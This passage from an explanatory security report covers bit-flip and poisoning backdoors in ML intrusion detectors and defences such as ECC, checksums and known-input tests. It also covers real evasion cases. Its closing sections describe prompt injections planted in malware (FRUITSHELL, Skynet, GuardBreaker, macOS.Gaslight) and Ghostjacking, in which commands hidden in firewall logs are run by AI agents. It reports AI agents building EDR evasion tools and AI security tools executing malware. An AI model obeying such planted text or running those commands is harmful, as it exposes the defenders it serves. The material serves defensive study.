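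The bit-flip search uses gradients, as the methods for altering inputs do, but changes the bits that store the network's weights. For each layer, it finds the bit whose change should increase the error most, flips it, records the error and restores the bit. It then keeps the one flip, across all layers, that increased the error most, and repeats the process on the altered network. The attacker needs the weights and a few hundred sample inputs, but no training data.

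An attacker may not need to search for the right bits to flip in floating-point weights, because a flip can hit a damaging bit by chance. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found eight cells that flipped and tried four of them on image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four fell on the bit that multiplies a weight by 65,536 when flipped. The other two fell on bits that barely change a weight, and had almost no effect on the classifiers.

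For each model, Lin and colleagues moved the weights to 50 random positions over the vulnerable cell and reported the worst result. With either of the two damaging cells, average accuracy over five models fell from 71% to less than 0.1%. Eight attempts were usually enough to destroy almost all of a model's accuracy. The attack worked only with the card's error correction switched off, and the same tests produced no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

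Low accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is answering at random, which would mainly be a loss of availability. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) compared two attacks on a small network that sorts images into ten classes. The earlier untargeted search needed 28 bit flips to reduce accuracy to about 10%. A targeted search needed four to make the network assign every image to one class the attacker chose, which also gives an accuracy of 10%. If an attacker did the same to an intrusion detector and chose the class "normal", every flow would pass.

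### Flips that choose the answer

A more careful attacker wants only certain inputs misclassified. The stealthiest version of T-BFA searches for bit flips that send one class of images to a chosen wrong class without changing how the network classifies other images. In a network with 88 million weight bits, about 27 flips caused every hen image in the test to be classified as a goose. The test contained only 25 hen images, and accuracy on the whole test set fell from 69% to about 59%, so an operator who measured accuracy regularly would notice. When the attack did not try to preserve the labels of other images, about 17 flips were enough, but accuracy fell to 32%.

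Rakin and colleagues also ran the attack on a real computer with an older type of memory. Two bit flips redirected 98.6% of the images from one class in a ten-class network. Accuracy on the other images was 80.6%, compared with about 92% overall before the attack. In a detector that sorts attacks by type, similar flips might make port scans pass as normal while floods still raised alarms. The attack is easier to notice in a detector with only two classes, because redirecting all malicious flows to "normal" stops all the alarms.

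OneFlip, the attack by Li and colleagues, avoids most of the damage by combining a single flip with a trigger, a pattern that the attacker adds to the input. The attacker selects a weight in the last layer that connects a neuron to the class they want. In the paper's illustration, a flip doubles this weight from 0.75 to 1.5. On ordinary inputs the neuron's output is about 0.1, so its contribution to the class score rises only from 0.075 to 0.15. The attacker then designs a trigger that raises the neuron's output to 10, which makes its contribution 15, enough to outweigh everything else.

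On four image datasets, the altered model assigned an average of 99.6% of images with the trigger to the chosen class. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 0.06%, or about six more mistakes per 10,000 images. The attack needs both the trigger and the flip, since on the ten-class dataset the trigger alone succeeded 14% of the time and the flip alone 10%, which is chance. About 15% of the weights in the last layer of that network were suitable for the attack. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) reports a similar result for models with whole-number weights, with 98.9% average success and no average loss of accuracy.

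Li and colleagues rate the practical risk as low. The attacker needs the exact model, which many companies keep secret, and a program running on the same machine. All of these experiments used image classifiers. Attacking a detector would be harder, because the trigger would have to consist of real packets, with the same limits as in an evasion attack. In the invented detector, however, the attack's own high packet rate is the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to add anything.

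### Backdoors planted before deployment

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the device, by influencing the traffic the operator uses to train the model. Suppose the invented detector had a fourth feature, equal to 1 if a flow uses some rare option and 0 otherwise. If the training data contained the option only in benign flows, the detector might learn a weight of −2.5 for it. Nearly all traffic would get the same score as before, but the malicious flow with the option set would have a weighted sum of −0.2 instead of 2.3, and would pass.

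In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) tested such an attack on models that summarise each machine's connections over 30 seconds. Their attacker can add connections to the traffic the operator collects, but can't remove any or change the operator's labels. The attacker also has a small sample of similar, labelled traffic.

The attacker first trains a decision tree on this sample to find the eight features that best separate malicious from benign traffic. The attacker then chooses high values for these features, at about the 95th percentile for malicious traffic, and finds a real malicious example with similar values. The connections that produced this example become the trigger. The attacker's software makes the same connections during otherwise benign activity, and the operator, who sees nothing wrong, labels the result benign. The model learns to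 associate the pattern with benign traffic. Later, the attacker's malware makes the same connections alongside its malicious activity.

On recordings of the Neris botnet, poisoning 0.1% of the training examples produced a success rate of up to 70% against a boosted decision tree model. With 1% poisoned, the best version of the attack reached 95%. The neural network was harder to poison, with success rates between about 40% and just over 70% depending on the type of trigger. When the network used features from an autoencoder instead of traffic statistics, the success rate was only 7% with 1% of the examples poisoned, and 63% with 10%. The success rates include only malicious examples that a clean model had classified correctly.

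The poisoned models still performed well on ordinary traffic, with their F1 score falling by less than 0.04 on average. Severi and colleagues also trained a standard anomaly detector on clean traffic and used it to search for the poisoned examples, but its F1 score was below 0.02. One version of the attack generates the trigger's connections with a statistical model to make them blend in. The team acknowledges that some of these connections might break the rules of TCP, so an attacker would have to check them first.

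### What error-correcting memory stops

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with each block of data. The version available on many workstation graphics cards apparently adds one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes. It can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error somewhere else. The circuit then "corrects" that supposed error, and the data stay wrong without a warning.

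Single flips, like the one in the invented detector, therefore do no harm with ECC on. ECC's overhead is moderate. Lin and colleagues measured slowdowns of 3–10% in machine-learning programs, and ECC takes up about 6.5% of the card's memory. Even so, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two cloud providers rented out vulnerable card models with ECC off by default.

ECC worked against the first attacks on graphics cards partly because those attacks caused few bit flips. GPUHammer produced about 16 per gigabyte. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards with ECC off. At that density, some flips fall in the same block. In the memory tested, 387 blocks had two flips, which ECC could detect but not correct, and two blocks had three.

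They then turned on ECC in one of the cards, an A6000, and caused an uncorrectable double-bit error about once an hour. When the card detects such an error, it stops all running programs and needs a reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. If the attacker started again after every reset, the card would be down about a quarter of the time. ECC therefore turns an integrity attack into denial of service, which the operator will notice.

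Some errors did more than crash the card. Triple errors passed without a warning, and a program could still use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after a double error. Lin and colleagues used these effects to gain administrator-level control with ECC on. They didn't test whether they could alter a model's answers this way, but an attacker with that much control wouldn't need to flip weights one by one.

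NVIDIA changed its advice accordingly. In August 2026, a security notice from OSG (2026), a group that shares computing power among researchers, passed on the company's recommendation to switch ECC on but not to treat it as complete protection. Operators should also limit which parts of the host's memory the card can reach, review who shares the card, and watch for corrected errors and unexpected resets. Corrected errors could give early warning of an attack. On the most vulnerable card in the GPUThor tests, there were about 300 bit flips for every block that contained two, so an attacker looking for double errors would probably cause many corrected ones first.

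### Checksums and fresh copies

A checksum is a short number calculated from a larger set of data. An operator can calculate one from the approved weights, keep it where an attacker can't change it, and later compare it with a checksum of the weights in memory. Checking the file on disk isn't enough, because Rowhammer changes only the copy in memory.

The simplest checksum adds up the weights. For the invented detector the sum is 96 − 64 − 80 = −48, and after the flip it is −176, so the checksum reveals the change. But if the attacker also flips the top bit of the packet-size weight, changing it from −64 to 64, the sum is −32 + 64 − 80 = −48 again, and the malicious flow's score falls further, to 0.29. A cryptographic checksum prevents this, because an attacker has no practical way to find a second set of weights with the same checksum.

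Timing is a harder problem because, as Li and colleagues point out, an attacker can flip a bit between two checks, and frequent checks take up processing time and memory bandwidth. If the operator checks every ten minutes and the attacker starts at a random moment, the 100-second attack on the invented detector has about an 83% chance of finishing before the next check. That check would still find the flip, since the attacker can't easily flip the bit back. The operator would then know that recent scores were unreliable and could rescore any stored traffic.

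Reloading the weights from a trusted copy removes a flip even if no one has noticed it. But the attacker can repeat the attack. In OneFlip's tests, the same memory cells remained vulnerable after the machine restarted. Loading the weights into a different part of memory would force the attacker to line them up with vulnerable cells again.

Retraining changes the weights, so flips the attacker prepared in advance mostly stop working. After Li and colleagues briefly retrained their ten-class model, average success fell to 13%, but the best combination of flip and trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. An attacker who couldn't read the new weights would have to find that combination by trial and error. An operator can also limit what each flip can do. In the T-BFA tests, when every weight was stored as a single bit, an attacker needed about 36 flips instead of about 5 to make the model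 put all images in one class, but the model's normal accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.2%.

All of these measures protect the weights, but an attacker can disrupt a model without changing them. GPUBreach uses bit flips to gain access to all of a graphics card's memory. In one demonstration, changing a single instruction in a standard mathematics library reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without changing any weights. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, also flipped a bit in running code, and report that this evaded all known defences because those defences check the model. A checksum can cover the code too if the operator knows which libraries the model uses, but it can't detect a brief voltage fault, which changes a result but no stored data.

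### Tests with known inputs

An operator can regularly run recorded flows, including attacks, through the detector and compare its outputs with those from when it was new. This test can reveal a flipped weight or altered code, but it can't expose evasion. In the invented detector, the malicious flow's score would drop from 0.91 to 0.475.

The test should compare scores as well as verdicts. The normal flow passes both before and after the flip, but its score changes from 0.08 to 0.17, which reveals the fault. The average flow would not work as a test because its packet rate is zero on the standardised scale, so the damaged weight has no effect on its score. Comparing exact scores should also detect OneFlip better than measuring accuracy, because six extra mistakes in 10,000 are easy to miss, while the flipped weight shifts the score of nearly every input that activates its neuron. The operator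 would have to allow for small rounding differences between machines.

A test can detect a brief fault in a calculation only if the fault happens during the test. Scoring each flow twice and comparing the results would catch most such faults, but it would double the computation. It would not catch a flipped weight, which gives the same wrong answer both times.

### Which of these catch a backdoor

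A backdoor from poisoned training data is part of the model that the operator approved, so most of these checks accept it.

| Measure | Flipped weight | Backdoor learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Corrects single flips | No, the stored bits are the intended ones |
| Checksum of the weights | Yes, at the next check | No, the checksum matches |
| Reloading a trusted copy | Removes it until the next flip | No, the copy contains the backdoor |
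| Tests with known inputs | Yes, if the inputs use the damaged weight | Only if a test happens to include the trigger |

A checksum or a trusted copy helps if someone swaps a clean model for a backdoored one after approval, for instance during delivery. If the training data was poisoned, the operator has to examine the model's behaviour or the data instead.

Some tools look for backdoors by reconstructing, for each class, a small change that makes the model assign any input to that class. A class that needs a much smaller change than the others is suspicious. This works better for an image classifier with dozens of classes than for a detector with two, where there is little to compare. Severi and colleagues note that many defences assume images or a particular type of model, and that removing suspicious training examples can also discard a lot of benign traffic.

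An operator could also train a second model on traffic from a different period or network, which the attacker is less likely to have influenced, and investigate flows that only one model flags. Two clean models trained on different traffic would also disagree fairly often, so this check adds alarms that someone has to read.

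## Whether attackers do this to systems in use

In laboratory tests, researchers have got malicious traffic past many detectors, but they chose the detector, the recorded traffic and the threshold themselves. A demonstration on a commercial product is stronger evidence, because the vendor made most of those choices. Only real fraud and intrusions show what attackers do when they have something to gain, and investigators learn of those only if somebody notices them.

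### Demonstrations on commercial products

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues take several evasion cases from it. The case closest to intrusion detection comes from the security company Palo Alto Networks. It reported evasion of a deep-learning detector for command-and-control traffic, the messages malware exchanges with its operator. The company also reported evasion of a detector for the domain names that botnets generate automatically. Infected machines try these names one after another to find their operator's server, so defenders can't cut the connection by blocking a single name.

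Researchers found a universal evasion of Cylance's malware detection model, an alteration that works on many different malicious files. This makes an attack much less work, because the attacker searches for an alteration once instead of once per file. Researchers also evaded Proofpoint's email protection, a product in use, with the transfer method from the laboratory. They trained a surrogate model and used what they learned from it against the real system.

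According to Vassilev and colleagues, none of these demonstrations led to attacks in the wild. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) is more critical of the "real-world" label on such cases, most of which come from ATLAS. In some, academics attacked production systems without malice, and it is unclear who would want to do the same maliciously. In others, a real attacker would not have achieved anything useful. The doubt about motive hardly applies to the cases above, since malware operators and spammers plainly want their traffic and emails to get through. It is less clear that fooling the model would be their easiest way to achieve this.

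### Fraud against a face check and a phishing detector

Several US state agencies used the face recognition service ID.me to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool these checks, or over 400 a day. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up photographs and videos of somebody else. That count leaves out any attempts that succeeded undetected. In 2022, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me's checks, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

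The ID.me cases are integrity attacks, but they don't show that fraudsters exploit weaknesses specific to neural networks, because a wig or another person's photograph might also fool a human clerk.

A study of phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords, comes closer to showing this. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) worked with large companies on three case studies. One examined a commercial detector that combines several models, each analysing a different aspect of a page's image, and passes pages to a human analyst when it is uncertain. Among 4,600 of these uncertain pages, the team found 100 adversarial examples, about 2%. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and the team found no sign that they had used an optimisation method.

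The sample leaves out the pages that fooled the detector completely, because those never reached the uncertain pile. Suppose attackers submit 900 crudely altered pages and 100 pages altered by an optimisation method, and the optimised pages are much more likely to pass:

| Detector's decision | Crude pages | Optimised pages | Optimised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 450 | 5 | 1.1% |
| Uncertain | 270 | 5 | 1.8% |
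| Passed | 180 | 90 | 33.3% |

An investigator who examined only the uncertain pages would conclude that almost no attackers optimise, although a third of the pages that got through were optimised. Manual inspection could add to the error, because a person can see a crop or a blur but might not notice a small change spread over the whole image. The study is good evidence that criminals use crude alterations and that some of these at least make a commercial detector's output uncertain, but it is weaker evidence that criminals use nothing else.

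### The dispute over gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues point out that practitioners remain sceptical of research on attacks against machine learning, despite thousands of papers. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", the title of their paper, became a slogan for the view that this research studies the wrong attacker.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to intrusion detection. A real attacker doesn't have the gradients of a deployed detector, operators don't design detectors for outsiders to query, and the links between traffic features rule out many of the changes a gradient method would make. The paper repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It considers blind changes, which need neither knowledge of the model nor queries, the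 most practical method. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks bring this kind of detector little benefit for the considerable resources they require.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier assessments treated the detector as fixed, but many modern models keep changing. An alteration that evades the detector may stop working after the operator retrains the model.

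On the other side of the debate, *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), which concerns Windows malware, argues that optimisation lets attackers produce adversarial examples automatically and on a large scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers may not compute gradients, but suggests that they could run much the same search by choosing changes at random, rather than with the gradient, and keeping the best result. This would probably take more attempts, which matters less as attempts become easier to make.

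NetMasquerade, the attack by Liu and colleagues, learned to evade detectors without using their gradients, so criminals who don't use gradients may still be searching systematically. However, random changes alone evaded the same detectors almost half the time. An attacker who can send a second flow if the first one fails has little reason to develop a better method.

The disagreement matters most for an operator with a limited budget. If attackers make only blind changes, an operator should first test the detector against random delays, padding and decoys, which costs little. An expensive defence against optimised attacks makes more sense once these simple changes no longer evade the detector, because attackers would then have a reason to optimise.

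### Automation in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, the security company Sophos uncovered a criminal operation that resembles the automated search researchers had warned about. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), the attackers used AI agents to develop malware and test it against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which run on individual computers and look for malicious programs and behaviour. Their software had nearly 80 modules for testing more than 70 evasion techniques. According to *Hackers Used Claude To Engineer 70 Antivirus Evasion Tactics, Sophos Finds*, one agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules, and others handled testing, stealth and documentation.

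The operation claimed rising success rates, but the investigators found that the evidence didn't support this. Their investigation began when an unfamiliar machine in a client's network set off alerts over files in a test folder. The attackers' failed attempts gave them away, as can also happen in query attacks on classifiers. The case also shows that criminals will search systematically for ways past a detector. It is less informative about attacks on neural networks, because endpoint products combine learned models with signatures and other rules, and an evasion technique may have been aimed at any of them.

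Wider surveys suggest that AI has so far increased malware developers' output more than their success. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, analyzed 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 (3%) had reached computers in real use. In one case, a developer built seven variants of a ransomware program in six days, a pace that suggested help from a language model. The company's file scanner classified all seven as malware, and its endpoint product raised an alert for every variant that ran.

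These results come from a company's account of what its own products caught, so a sample that every product passed as harmless would be unlikely to appear among the 405. The count shows that much AI-assisted malware fails but doesn't measure how much evades detection.

Sophos reviewed its casework from July 2025 to June 2026. Staff had tagged 86 cases for AI involvement, but the company confirmed that attackers had used AI in only 34 of them. Analysts' investigations added four more, including one in which the attacker used the AI coding tool Cursor to help evade detection. Most reporting on "AI attacks" concerns the use of AI to write attacks, which is different from attacking an AI model.

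The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combine software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools work faster than people, search exhaustively, adapt immediately after a failure and cost little to run at scale. But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attacks exploited, and said the tools gave attackers no capability beyond those of a typical attacker. It thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

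This supports the sceptics' view of attackers' methods. An attacker who finds a forgotten key or an unprotected interface can get in without altering any packets to fool a detector. The NCSC also describes the tools as noisy and easy to detect, which suggests that their users aren't trying hard to hide. However, investigators are more likely to see noisy attacks than quiet ones.

The NCSC's findings on cost support the other side. A program that tries every option and adapts to each failure can do the kind of work that a black-box evasion attack requires. The agency warned that future tools might put more emphasis on stealth. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risks for all organisations. The November report describes what attackers had already done,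 mostly with cheaper models, so it is a poor guide to what they will do once they have better ones.

### Instructions hidden in what a security tool reads

Security teams increasingly give suspicious files to a language model and ask whether the files are malicious. The model receives the question and the file's contents together as text. If the file contains a sentence that resembles an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Logs and network traffic create the same risk when a model reads them, because both can contain text that an outsider wrote.

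A computer ignores comments when it runs a script, so an attacker can write anything in them without changing what the malware does. This avoids the main obstacle to evading a packet-based detector, which is that the altered packets still have to carry out the attack. The attacker also needs no surrogate model or queries to write the comments.

FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, is an early example. A comment at the top falsely tells AI models that they need not analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026), of the security group Cisco Talos, found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different actors over the following 15 months. Fetterman traced such techniques through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025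 and July 2026. Reuse by unrelated attackers suggests that they consider the comment worth adding, but adding it takes so little effort that they don't need much reason to expect it to work.

Another early sample, which its author named Skynet, contained a request to forget all previous instructions and answer that there was no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as apparently half-finished and perhaps only an experiment. The "Hades" campaign planted malicious packages in a public library of Python software. Reports on the campaign describe a similar instruction to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

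Other attackers try to stop the analysis altogether. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contains a request for help building a nuclear weapon, apparently so that the model will refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. In another case, somebody filled the start of a software package with tens of thousands of copies of "You're absolutely right!" to use up the text the model could process at once. The leaked code of the Shai-Hulud malware contained a string intended to stop Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, from analysing it.

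SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) documents a more elaborate attempt in malware for Apple computers. SentinelLABS attributes the malware with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks, insufficient memory and repeated failures. Their format imitates the markers that an analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from the file's contents. A model that treated the messages as real could end its analysis as if its session had failed.

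| Case | Intended effect | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Four malware families, January 2025 to July 2026 | A harmless verdict or a failed analysis | Best techniques steered about 35% of Fetterman's test runs |
| Skynet, June 2025 | A harmless verdict | Failed against OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 |
| Hades packages | A harmless verdict or a refusal | No success reported |
| Package with repeated text | An analysis that runs out of room | No success reported |
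| macOS.Gaslight, June 2026 | An abandoned or refused analysis | No test reported |
| GuardBreaker, September 2026 | A refusal | No bypassed product publicly identified |

SentinelLABS reported that none of the static scanners on VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products on uploaded files, detected the macOS malware a month after it was uploaded. That isn't evidence that the false messages worked, because these scanners generally match patterns in a file and don't interpret the meaning of text. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that the public evidence on GuardBreaker shows what the attackers intended, but not that any particular model or product failed.

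Fetterman's 35% success rate is therefore the clearest sign that these instructions can work. Typical techniques did worse, since the figure applies to the best ones, but it is still high enough to matter if a single model decides whether a file gets through. If an operator instead asks three different models and investigates when any objects, an attack has to fool all three. That would happen about 4% of the time if each model is fooled 35% of the time and their errors are independent. Models tend to share weaknesses, so the real figure would probably be higher.

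These attempts also bear on the dispute over gradients. The attackers clearly meant to attack a model, because a comment addressed to an AI model has no other purpose. But they wrote ordinary sentences and, as far as the published cases show, did no optimisation. So attackers do target the models that defenders use, as the researchers warned, but with simple methods, as the sceptics expected.

### Refusals, agents and logs

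A comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon can make the model refuse to analyze a file, but the refusal doesn't classify the file as harmless. At the level of the model, GuardBreaker is an attack on availability, like the package that fills the model's input with repeated text. It becomes evasion only if the surrounding system lets files through when the analysis fails, as a monitor that fails open does with traffic. BugsToday recommends that a refusal trigger further investigation, never approval. This prevents this evasion but takes some staff time, since an attacker could put the same comment in many harmless files to create work for the analysts.

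Fetterman argues that this kind of attack is always detectable because the text has to be readable for the model to follow it. A search for the exact wording of the FRUITSHELL comment would find all ten scripts that contain it, but an attacker can evade that kind of signature by rewording the comment. Searching files for any text that addresses an AI model or imitates its instructions would be more reliable. Such text is unusual in legitimate software outside AI products. Fetterman and SentinelLABS advise developers to build their tools so that text from a sample is never treated as an instruction. ESET notes that current language models can't reliably separate sample text from instructions, so this protection has to come largely from the software around the model.

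The consequences are more serious when the model can run commands on a computer. Some analysis tools already allowed this in 2025, according to Check Point Research. *AI security tools can be manipulated into running malware, researchers warn* (Sandle, July 2026) reported on research called Friendly Fire, in which AI security tools ran the malicious code they were supposed to guard against.

A month later, researchers at Tenet Security demonstrated an attack they called Ghostjacking, in which AI agents carried out commands hidden in security logs. Antipov (2026) describes the demonstration in *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл* ("The firewall blocked an attack, and then carried it out itself"). A firewall that blocks a malicious request usually records part of it, so text in the request can reach an agent that later reads the log. Blocking the request may help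 the attacker, because agents are especially likely to examine blocked requests.

Researchers carried out both attacks successfully, but neither report describes criminals doing the same. An operator can limit the damage from hidden instructions even without a way to prevent them. An agent that reads logs doesn't need permission to run programs or change firewall rules. If it can only write a summary for an analyst, the hidden text can at worst make that summary wrong, and the analyst can still check the original log.
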